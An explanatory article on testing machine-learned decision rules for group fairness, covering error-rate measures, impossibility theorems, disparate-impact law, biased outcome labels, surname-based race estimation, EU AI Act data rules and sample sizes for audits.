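# Testing machine-learned decision rules for fairness before use, and the people who supervise them

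## What a decision rule is and how its fairness is measured

A machine-learned decision rule turns recorded facts about a person into a score, and the score into a decision, such as whether to interview, lend to or investigate that person. A computer program derives the scoring formula from past cases whose outcomes are already recorded. Employers use such rules to screen job applicants, and lenders use them to decide on credit. Some US courts consult a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again.

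Testing a rule for fairness means comparing how it treats protected groups, which are groups of people who share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race or sex. In a pre-release test, testers make this comparison before the rule affects anyone. The arithmetic involves only percentages, but there are several sensible percentages to compare, and a rule that treats two groups alike on one of them will usually treat them differently on another.

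### From past loans to a decision

An invented bank, with invented numbers, can serve as an example. Its customers default far more often than real ones, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The bank has records of several thousand old loans. Each record shows whether the borrower had missed a payment elsewhere in the year before applying, and whether the borrower's debts at the time exceeded half a year's income. Each record also has an outcome label, "repaid" or "defaulted", which is the recorded answer that the program must learn to predict.

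In a case this small, training only requires counting. Among the old borrowers, 80% of those with both warning signs defaulted, as did 36% of those with one sign and 4% of those with neither, so the scores are 0.80, 0.36 and 0.04. A real model may draw on hundreds of facts, and the training program adjusts numerical weights until the scores fit the past outcomes as closely as it can. Each score is still an estimate of how often people with a given record had the outcome.

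The bank turns scores into decisions by refusing anyone who scores above a cut-off of 0.50. The score and the cut-off together make the decision rule. The bank chooses the cut-off rather than deriving it from the data. With the same model and a cut-off of 0.30, it would refuse everybody with even one warning sign, which would prevent more defaults but also turn away more people who would have repaid.

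The bank tests the rule on 2,000 past borrowers whom it left out of the training, 1,000 from Group A and 1,000 from Group B. Group membership is not one of the rule's inputs, but the warning signs are more common in Group A. There, 500 people show both signs, 250 show one and 250 show neither. In Group B, 200 show both, 25 show one and 775 show neither. The scores are accurate in both groups, since 80% of the people in each group who score 0.80 had defaulted, and the two lower scores also match the default rates. The table below compares the rule's decisions with what actually happened.

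| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule refuses, borrower had defaulted (true positive) | 400 | 160 |
| Rule refuses, borrower had repaid (false positive) | 100 | 40 |
| Rule approves, borrower had defaulted (false negative) | 100 | 40 |
| Rule approves, borrower had repaid (true negative) | 400 | 760 |

"Positive" means only that the rule predicts the outcome. A positive is bad news for a loan applicant because the predicted outcome is default. In hiring, the outcome is good work, so a positive leads to an interview.

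### The measures

Every common fairness measure is a fraction built from those eight numbers.

| Measure | Fraction | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | defaulters ÷ whole group | 500/1,000 = 50% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| Selection rate | approved ÷ whole group | 500/1,000 = 50% | 800/1,000 = 80% |
| Impact ratio | selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | 50/80 = 0.625 | 80/80 = 1 |
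| True positive rate | defaulters refused ÷ all defaulters | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | repayers refused ÷ all repayers | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |
| False discovery rate | repayers refused ÷ everyone refused | 100/500 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |
| False positive share | repayers refused ÷ whole group | 100/1,000 = 10% | 40/1,000 = 4% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the rule picks out. Testers count the people who get a benefit, such as a loan or an interview, or whom the rule flags for a burden, such as a fraud investigation.

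The last three rows are easy to mix up because they all count the same wrongly refused people, 100 in Group A and 40 in Group B, and differ only in what they divide by. The false positive rate divides by the number of repayers, which gives a reliable borrower's risk of being refused. The false discovery rate divides by the number of people refused, which gives the proportion of refusals that are mistaken. The false positive share divides by the whole group. In Group A, the repayers and the refused both number 500, so the false positive rate and the false discovery rate are equal.

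So the bank can truthfully report that its rule catches 80% of defaulters in each group and that a fifth of its refusals in each group are wrong, even though a reliable borrower from Group A is four times as likely to be refused as one from Group B.

### Why the measures conflict

This dispute became public over COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for black and white defendants. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) checked both claims on records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. She found that both were true and showed that they were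 mathematically linked.

Her argument takes a few lines of algebra. Consider one group of N people, and write:

- p for the base rate, the share who have the outcome
- TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate
- PPV, the positive predictive value, for the share of flagged people who do have the outcome, which is one minus the false discovery rate

The group contains p × N people with the outcome, and the rule flags a share TPR of them, so there are TPR × p × N true positives. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, because that is how the wrong flags stand to the right ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. The false positive rate divides that number by the people without the outcome, of whom there are (1 − p) × N. N cancels, and what remains is

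FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In the bank's test, TPR and PPV are both 0.8 in both groups, so the second factor is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for each and only the first factor differs. In Group A, the base rate is 50%, so the first factor is 1 and the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%. In the other group, the base rate is 20%, so the first factor is 0.25 and the false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. Group A's rate is higher because more defaulters mean more refusals. A fifth of refusals are wrong in both groups, so Group A has more wrong refusals, and they fall on a smaller number of reliable borrowers.

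The bank could require equal false positive rates, but the groups would then differ on another measure. Suppose its rule had a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. In Group B, it would refuse 160 defaulters and 160 repayers, so half of its refusals would be wrong, compared with a fifth in Group A. Alternatively, the bank could keep PPV at 0.8 and lower Group A's false positive rate to 5% to match Group B's, but by the formula it could then catch only 20% of Group A's defaulters.

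In the COMPAS data the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV and TPR are equal for both groups, the formula gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The gap ProPublica found was wider, partly because the tool also flagged a larger share of the black defendants who did reoffend. Moving the cut-off would not have helped, since Chouldechova also found large gaps in the error rates at the higher cut-off that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

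A related theorem concerns the scores themselves, before anyone picks a cut-off. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that three fairness conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The first condition is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that 36% of the people in each group who score 0.36 have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not have it also get the same average score in both groups. The bank's scores meet the first condition exactly but fail the other two. Repayers average 0.29 in Group A and 0.08 in Group B, while defaulters average 0.71 and 0.66.

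Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that all three conditions can be nearly satisfied together only if the data have nearly equal base rates or allow nearly perfect prediction. Their proof makes no assumption about where the scores come from, so it applies to a committee of loan officers as much as to a program.

None of this settles whether a particular gap is wrong. The formula explains the bank's 20% and 5% but does not justify them, and its base rate comes from the outcome labels, which may be faulty. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the choice of measure depends on what a flag does to a person. The main concern is people flagged in error if a flag brings a harsher sentence, but people the rule missed if it brings extra support. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue in *Testing discrimination in practice* that no single criterion is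 both necessary and sufficient for fairness, and that passing a test does not certify a system as fair. Somebody has to choose which measure to use, as officials in Amsterdam did with a model for screening welfare applications.

### Unequal treatment, unequal results and the four-fifths rule

Much of the vocabulary comes from US employment law, which separates two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) calls it the relatively straightforward kind. Disparate impact means unequal results for groups from a rule that is neutral on its face. The bank's rule is neutral on its face because it never reads group membership, but it approves 50% of one group and 80% of the other.

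The Supreme Court brought disparate impact into employment law in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black workers, and neither had much to do with job performance. The Supreme Court held the requirements unlawful even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the three steps of a claim today. First, the worker shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less disparate impact that the employer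 refuses to adopt.

The four-fifths rule is a first step in such an inquiry. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and a higher ratio as no such evidence (EEOC, 2024). A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual.

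The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal test of discrimination. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) trace it to 1972 California guidance. By one recollection, the drafters chose 80% as a compromise between those who wanted 70% and those who wanted 90%. Officials wanted a check that staff could do without statistical training. The federal agencies wrote that the figure was "not intended as a legal definition". Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and one federal court found that meeting the four-fifths rule was not enough to defeat a claim. US fair-lending regulations do not mention the rule in this context, so the bank's 0.625 has no official standing, though the same figure would draw attention in hiring. Watkins and Chen reasonably object that popular fairness software computes the ratio and labels it "disparate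 impact", which presents an initial check as a legal finding.

Even as a rule of thumb, it may not last much longer in federal practice. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they attach liability to unequal effects without regard to likely intent, and so push employers towards decisions based on race. In its view, only practices with no plausible connection to the job should create liability. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission for November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The legal opinion does not amend the statute or end private claims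 or claims under state law, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out.

The two prohibitions can also conflict, so anyone who changes a rule after a bad test result must avoid violating either. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better on it. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. An employer that equalized error rates by giving each group its own cut-off would face the same objection more directly. The Office of Legal Counsel treats even race-neutral changes as intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter the racial balance, so changing the inputs or the cut-off for everyone looks safer but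 may still face that objection.

### Supervising the rule and reviewing the case

People can supervise a decision rule both before its release and while it is in use. Before release, they can supervise the rule as a whole by choosing the measure, running the test, moving the cut-off, sending the model back for retraining or declining to use it. Some laws require a test of this kind. Once the rule is in use, supervision usually takes the form of case review, in which a person checks individual recommendations before they take effect. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note in *Testing discrimination in practice* that so-called automated systems rarely run without any human judgement.

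A loan officer who reviews cases at the invented bank sees one file at a time. The applicant has both warning signs and a score of 0.80. Four in five such people default, and unless the officer has information that the model lacks, she cannot tell whether this applicant is the one in five who will repay. She also cannot see the gap between 20% and 5% in any single file, because it appears only in counts of many borrowers. But she can discover that the missed payment was another bank's clerical error, which no table of 2,000 borrowers would have shown.

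Corrections by the bank's officers also change the figures that the pre-release test produced. Say the officers approve 20 of the 40 reliable borrowers whom the rule would refuse in Group B, but only 10 of the 100 in Group A, perhaps because Group B's applicants more often send in supporting papers. Although every reversal is correct, the gap between the groups widens in relative terms. The false positive rate falls to 18% in Group A and 2.5% in Group B, so a reliable borrower from Group A is now about seven times as likely to be refused as one from Group B, up from four times before the review.

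## The data a test needs: true outcomes and group membership

The invented bank could work out its error rates because each of its 2,000 test records showed whether the borrower repaid and which group the borrower belonged to. Real organisations often lack one of these facts, and sometimes both. A tester who does not know which group people belong to cannot compare groups. If the outcomes are missing, the tester can calculate only the selection rate and the impact ratio, because every other measure depends on who defaulted. Even a complete column can be misleading, and this is harder to notice than missing values.

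### Labels that record something other than the aim

An outcome label is whatever somebody recorded, which may not be what the rule's users care about. The best-known case comes from US health care, where commercial programs identify patients with complex illnesses for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, these programs score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used program's scores at a large academic hospital, together with its inputs and the patients' later health records. Their sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile for the extra help, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

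The program did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. It passed a test against costs, since Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The researchers then tested the scores against illness instead. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Measurements of blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function and anaemia showed the same pattern.

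The two results fit together because the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and competing demands from work, and to worse relations between Black patients and their doctors. Whatever the causes, a program that predicts costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

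To see how much this mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group above that cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real rule could achieve that, because the swaps used illness counts that nobody knew when the program scored the patients. To get a more realistic estimate, the researchers trained new models that differed only in their label and tested them on held-out patients. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's.

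The doctors who reviewed the cases made little difference to the share of Black patients in the program. Of the patients who entered, 19.2% were Black, while random picks among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a gap that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level would have given 26.9%.

### Labels that repeat past decisions

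In hiring, the label is often an earlier human decision. Amazon trained an experimental recruiting tool on a decade of its own résumé data, and the tool learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two all-women colleges. Amazon abandoned the project, as Webster (2025) recounts in *Fairness Is Not Enough*. Webster also warns against measuring success by how long people stay in the job, because groups may differ in this for reasons unrelated to how well they work.

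If a tester checks such a rule against the same kind of records, the test counts the rule as correct when it repeats the recruiters' mistakes. Suppose that 50 younger and 50 older applicants are suitable for a job. Past managers recognised all the younger ones as suitable but only 30 of the older ones. A rule trained on the managers' decisions invites 40 of the younger applicants, 27 of the 30 older applicants whom the managers recognised, and 3 of the 20 whom they overlooked.

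| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Suitable according to the records | 50 | 30 |
| True positive rate according to the records | 40/50 = 80% | 27/30 = 90% |
| Actual true positive rate | 40/50 = 80% | 30/50 = 60% |

In the test, the rule appears to serve older applicants better by 10 points, but it actually serves them worse by 20. The records list the 20 overlooked people as unsuitable, so when the rule turns down 17 of them, the test counts those rejections as correct. If the rule had invited 24 of the 30 recognised applicants instead of 27, the test would have shown no gap.

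An employer normally has no way to fill in the bottom row, but audit studies come closer. In an audit study, researchers send employers made-up applications that differ in only one trait, so a difference in callbacks must come from that trait. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) used data from an earlier study that had sent about 40,000 résumés to more than 13,000 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30, but only 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. The applicants were equally qualified by design, so the two rates should have been the same. The researchers therefore knew roughly how many labels age discrimination had distorted, though not which ones.

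The researchers trained models to predict callbacks, let each model invite the top 16% of applicants, and compared false positive rates. A false positive here is an invitation to someone whose label is "no callback", so a higher rate among younger applicants means the rule favours them. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had a false positive rate 3.8 percentage points higher for younger applicants. The researchers then applied a common remedy, deleting older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both groups had the same callback rate. On the original test labels, the gap became 3.1 points in favour of older applicants, so the remedy seemed to have overcorrected.

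The researchers next repaired the test labels. For every résumé, a model estimated the chance of a callback if the applicant were younger and if the applicant were older. The researchers used the difference to choose which labels to change, taking callbacks from younger applicants and giving them to older ones until the two groups' callback rates matched. Against the repaired labels, the same random forest favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points, and a neural network trained in the same way favoured them by 9.5. When the researchers also repaired the training labels, the random forest's gap fell to 1.7 points.

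In ordinary hiring records, age correlates with other traits that employers value. Sariola and colleagues imitated this by resampling the data until 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that made callbacks more likely. After the same remedy, the neural network appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points when tested on the original labels, and younger applicants by 27 points when tested on the repaired ones.

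The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain. The repaired labels are a model's guesses, and nobody knows which applicants deserved a call. The published procedure picks the older applicants for whom age seemed to matter least. This contradicts the stated aim of correcting decisions that age had determined, and may be a misprint. The models also predicted callbacks only slightly better than chance. But the invented example shows that the reversal does not depend on these details. It can happen whenever a rule has learned the same prejudice that distorted the labels.

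### Outcomes that nobody saw

All 2,000 borrowers in the bank's test had received loans. The bank has no label for the people its officers turned away, because nobody can repay or default on a loan they never got. Employers have the same problem, since they have performance ratings only for the people they hired. So do fraud investigators, who learn the truth only about the people they investigate.

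Suppose the bank's officers had also refused 200 applicants from Group A who would have repaid, mostly because of the same two warning signs that the new rule uses. The rule would refuse 140 of them too. The test put Group A's false positive rate at 100/500, or 20%, but with these missing people included it would be 240/700, or 34%. Adding more records of the same kind would not correct the error, because they would all describe people the officers approved.

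The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the applicants the rule would refuse and see whether they repay. This is expensive, because the bank would expect four in five applicants with both warning signs to default. It could instead check whether refused applicants repaid another lender, but this covers only people another lender accepted, who are probably better risks than the rest. Or it could assume that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same recorded facts. That assumption fails if the officers acted on something they did not write down, such as an applicant's manner or accent. The audit study avoids the problem only because its outcome is the callback decision itself, which every made-up applicant receives.

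### Why group membership goes unrecorded

Fairness rules often restrict the data that a fairness test needs, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) point out in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. US lenders may not discriminate by race, but they also generally may not ask for an applicant's race. Mortgages are an exception, because a separate law requires lenders to record the applicant's race. A bank can therefore count its refusals by race for home loans but not for car loans.

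Even where asking about group membership is lawful, people may decline, often because they worry about how the organisation will use the answer. Disability is especially difficult to record. US law generally bars employers from asking about it before making a job offer, many people prefer not to disclose it, and it covers such different conditions that a single yes-or-no column would hide most of what a tester wants to know. Published audits of hiring tools also lack group membership data for some applicants.

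### Estimating race from a surname and an address

When race is missing, US analysts often estimate it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, came out of research on health disparities. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, used estimated race in a series of car-loan cases beginning with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics objected that guesses could not justify such large penalties. Draft rules for insurers in Colorado also provide for the use of estimated race.

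The method combines two sets of census figures. One gives the racial make-up of the people who bear each surname. The other gives, for each race, the share of all its members who live in a particular area. For each race the analyst multiplies the two figures, and then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

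In a simplified, invented example with only two races, 60% of the people with an applicant's surname are White and 40% are Black. Her neighbourhood is home to 1 in every 10,000 White people in the country and 5 in every 10,000 Black people. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White and 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 for Black, so the probability that she is Black is 2.0/2.6, or 77%. Analysts often then label her with the most likely race, although some count her as 0.77 of a Black applicant and 0.23 of a White one. A newer version of the method also includes the first name in the multiplication.

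The multiplication is valid only if surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. That condition holds only approximately, because relatives who share a surname often live near each other.

North Carolina's voters report their race when they register, so the estimates can be checked against what they reported. Xin and colleagues applied the version with first names to 1.85 million of these voters and gave each one the most likely label. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

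| Race | Share of the race's voters who got the right label | Share of people with the label who report that race |
|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | 86% |
| Black | 65% | 74% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 74% |
| Asian | 57% | 67% |

The paper gives the right-hand column as the method's accuracy. For Black voters, that column makes the method look more accurate than the other column does. The method labelled about a third of Black voters White.

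### What the errors do to a measured gap

Wrong group labels can make a gap look smaller than it is. The bank refuses 50% of Group A and 20% of Group B, a gap of 30 points. Suppose it had to estimate membership, and that 74% of the people it labelled Group A and 86% of those it labelled Group B really belonged there, as with the Black and White labels in North Carolina. It would then measure refusal rates of 0.74 × 50 + 0.26 × 20 = 42% for Group A and 0.86 × 20 + 0.14 × 50 = 24% for Group B. The measured gap would shrink to 18 points, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.625 to 0.76.

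This calculation assumes that mislabelled people are typical of their group, which is often untrue. The method tends to assign people the most common race where they live. It therefore tends to miss Black people in mostly White areas, so the estimated Black group comes disproportionately from mostly Black areas, where incomes and prices may differ. This can make the measured gap larger.

Both effects appeared when Xin and colleagues matched the voters to car-insurance prices. By self-reported race, the average price for Black voters was $2.66 a month higher than for White voters. Dilution alone would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but using estimated race increased it to $3.42. The gap was still about 30% too large after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the area's income, poverty and unemployment. For Hispanic and Asian voters, estimated race made the unadjusted gaps somewhat too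 small. The prices were averages for a standard driver of a given age and sex in each postal area, so address influenced both the price and the estimated race. Estimated race might exaggerate gaps less in data where outcomes vary more from person to person.

Other research has found errors in both directions. Xin and colleagues report that two studies of mortgage data found that using estimated race exaggerated disparities, while later work on loans found cases where it understated them. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) worked out when each error occurs and showed that the result can depend heavily on the arbitrary probability threshold at which the analyst assigns a race. A tester therefore cannot rely on a standard correction.

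Some researchers have proposed more careful estimates. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) calculate the full range of gaps that the available data allow, which can be wide. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) obtain a single figure by assuming that surname is unrelated to the outcome after accounting for race, address and other recorded facts. This assumption seems plausible for a program that never reads names, but less so for an employer who does, or where surnames distinguish richer from poorer communities within one race. No method based on names and addresses helps measure gaps by disability.

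Asking people their race is still better where the law permits it. Xin and colleagues also mention trusted third parties, which could hold the answers and run the comparison without telling the company anyone's race.

### Sensitive data under EU law

EU data protection law lists racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation among its "special categories" of data, which organisations may process only under specific exceptions. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European employer can test for gaps between men and women much more easily than for gaps between ethnic groups.

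Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally allowed providers, the companies that develop AI systems or have them developed, to use special-category data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. High-risk systems include tools for hiring and for access to essential services. In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with a broader exception in a new Article 4a.

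The conditions are largely the same as before. An organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the job. It must limit re-use of the sensitive data, protect them with measures such as pseudonymisation, and control and document who has access. It must keep the data from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It must also record why it needed the data.

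The biggest change is that the exception now also covers deployers (organisations that use an AI system) and providers of systems that are not high-risk. They may use sensitive data only to look for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, and the new provision does not require them to look for such biases. According to the regulation's preamble, deployers can cause bias through their own actions, and a tool for assessing permit applications can shut people out of public services without counting as high-risk.

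The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary". In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked for the standard to remain "strictly necessary", the National Law Review reported, and the Council and the Parliament restored the stricter wording, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The campaign group EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) still lists special-category data among the areas where the Omnibus weakens or complicates safeguards. Since the conditions barely changed, the added risk comes mainly from the larger number of organisations that may now hold such data.

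The move also made the exception available sooner. The old exception was among the duties for high-risk systems, most of which now start on 2 December 2027 in areas such as hiring. Article 4a is in a chapter that already applies, so organisations have been able to use it since the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026.

Two of the conditions may cause problems. The ban on access by other parties seems to rule out the trusted third parties that Xin and colleagues recommend, unless a contractor working on the organisation's instructions does not count as another party. And a company that deletes its data after correcting a bias will have to ask people about their origin or health again to test the next version of the rule.

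## How many cases a fairness test needs

The invented bank tested its rule on 1,000 borrowers from each group. A different 1,000 from each group would have given somewhat different percentages. A tester needs to know how large a gap chance alone could produce, and how many people it takes to detect a gap that matters. A few hundred people per group can be enough to compare selection rates, but comparing error rates for a small group can take hundreds of thousands of people.

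### Comparing two selection rates

Suppose that an employer's rule would, in the long run, invite 50% of men and 40% of women, an impact ratio of 0.8. The employer sees only a sample. If the true selection rate is p and the sample contains n people, the measured rate typically misses p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), which statisticians call the standard error. For 100 men it is 5 percentage points. A gap between two measured rates contains the luck of both samples, so with n people in each group its standard error is

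√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n]

The tester then makes two choices. The significance level is the risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. At the usual 5%, the tester reports a gap only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, calculated as if both groups shared their average rate, p̄. Power is the chance of catching a real gap of a given size. For 80% power, the true gap must lie a further 0.842 standard errors above the reporting threshold. Adding the two distances, setting the sum equal to the true gap and solving for n gives

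n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For 50% and 40%, p̄ is 45%. The terms in the bracket are 1.379 and 0.589, the square of their sum is 3.87, and dividing by 0.1² gives 388 people per group. With that many people, the employer reports any measured gap above 7 points, and if the true gap is 10 points, the measured gap exceeds that threshold in 80% of samples. With only 100 people per group, the threshold rises to 14 points, and the employer misses the same 10-point gap in about 70% of samples.

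A more selective employer might invite 5% of men and 4% of women. The impact ratio is still 0.8, but the formula now gives about 6,745 people per group. The numerator is almost six times smaller because low rates vary less from sample to sample, but the denominator is a hundred times smaller because it is the square of the gap, which is ten times smaller.

Some testers flag a rule only if the gap is significant and the measured impact ratio is below 0.8. If the true ratio is exactly 0.8, about half of all samples will show a ratio above 0.8, so this test misses the gap at least half the time, however large the sample is.

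*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a slightly simpler formula, which yields 385 in the first example. The tester can also use it to subtract a tolerated gap. If the employer accepts a difference of up to 5 points and wants to know whether the real one is larger, the calculation uses only the remaining 5 points of the 10-point gap, and the number of people needed in each group roughly quadruples to 1,540.

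### How the requirements multiply

These figures are for each group being compared, and some groups are small. If Black women make up 2% of applicants, a random sample needs 19,400 applicants to include 388 Black women. The test needs fewer Black women if the comparison group is large, because chance then has little effect on that group's measured rate. If the employer compares Black women with a group that makes up 30% of applicants, about 207 Black women are enough, but the sample still needs more than 10,000 applicants to include them.

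Comparing error rates takes more cases, because each rate is calculated from only some of the people in a group. The true positive rate, for example, uses only those who have the outcome. At a base rate of 7%, finding 388 such people takes about 5,540 labelled cases per group, and getting each label may require making a loan or carrying out an investigation. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, a random sample would need about 277,000 people to include that many of its members.

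Singh and colleagues tried their formula on a model that predicts from US census survey data whether someone has a high income. Testing for a 9-point gap in selection rates between Black and white people required 855 cases in total. An 11-point gap in true positive rates required 1,379 despite being wider, and a 3-point gap in false positive rates required 6,540. These totals assume the tester can sample each group separately. A random sample of 855 people from the same data would include fewer than 60 Black people.

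Real audits often fall far short of such numbers. *KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark for auditing clinical risk models, covers 78 patient groups with a median of 308 test patients each. The smallest group, Black patients without insurance, has 30. The paper estimates that detecting a 5-point gap requires roughly 8,000 patients per group, which none of the 78 groups reaches. That estimate looks slightly low, since the paper's own simulation gives 73% power at 8,000 and 88% at 12,000.

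Very small groups cannot produce a significant result. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if a rule refuses 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before a tester can conclude that the rule disadvantages it. A quick check gives the same figure. Under equal treatment, 35 people would all be refused with probability 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, which is the false-alarm risk that a 5% test allows in each direction.

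Many audits skip these calculations and flag any gap above a fixed size, such as 10 points. Ferrara and colleagues split the COMPAS data at random 20 times, retraining and testing a model on each split. For one small combined group, the gap exceeded 10 points in about half the splits, but their own test found every time that the data did not establish a gap. In a large group from another dataset, a smaller gap fell below the fixed threshold even though the data did establish it. The measured gap can also vary widely without retraining, as Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) found in *From Fragile to Certified* when they kept each model fixed and repeatedly drew 1,000 cases.

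For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian method. They first treat every combination of rates as equally plausible, then update this assumption with the observed counts and draw many possible values of the gap from the updated distribution. If the middle 95% of those values excludes zero, the tester reports a gap. This method avoids a formula that is unreliable for small counts, but the range it produces is still wide.

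### False alarms from testing many groups

A tester who checks many groups is likely to find some gaps by chance. If a rule treats everyone equally and the tester makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each must meet a level of 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The correction also makes real gaps harder to find, so telling 50% from 40% takes about 738 people per group instead of 388.

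The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It uses p-values, where a p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the true gap were zero. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 5% times its rank, divided by the number of comparisons. The tester finds the largest p-value that is at or below its limit, and flags that group and every group with a smaller one. The table shows an invented audit with ten comparisons.

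| Rank | p-value | Limit | Meets its limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.010 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 to 10 | above 0.05 | 0.035 to 0.050 | No | No |

Without a correction, the tester would flag six groups, and with Bonferroni only one. Benjamini-Hochberg flags four. The second group misses its own limit but is flagged because the third and fourth meet theirs. With this method, on average at most 5% of the flags will be false alarms if the comparisons are independent or tend to err in the same direction. Statisticians call this controlling the false discovery rate, which is defined as in the bank's table but here counts flagged groups instead of flagged people.

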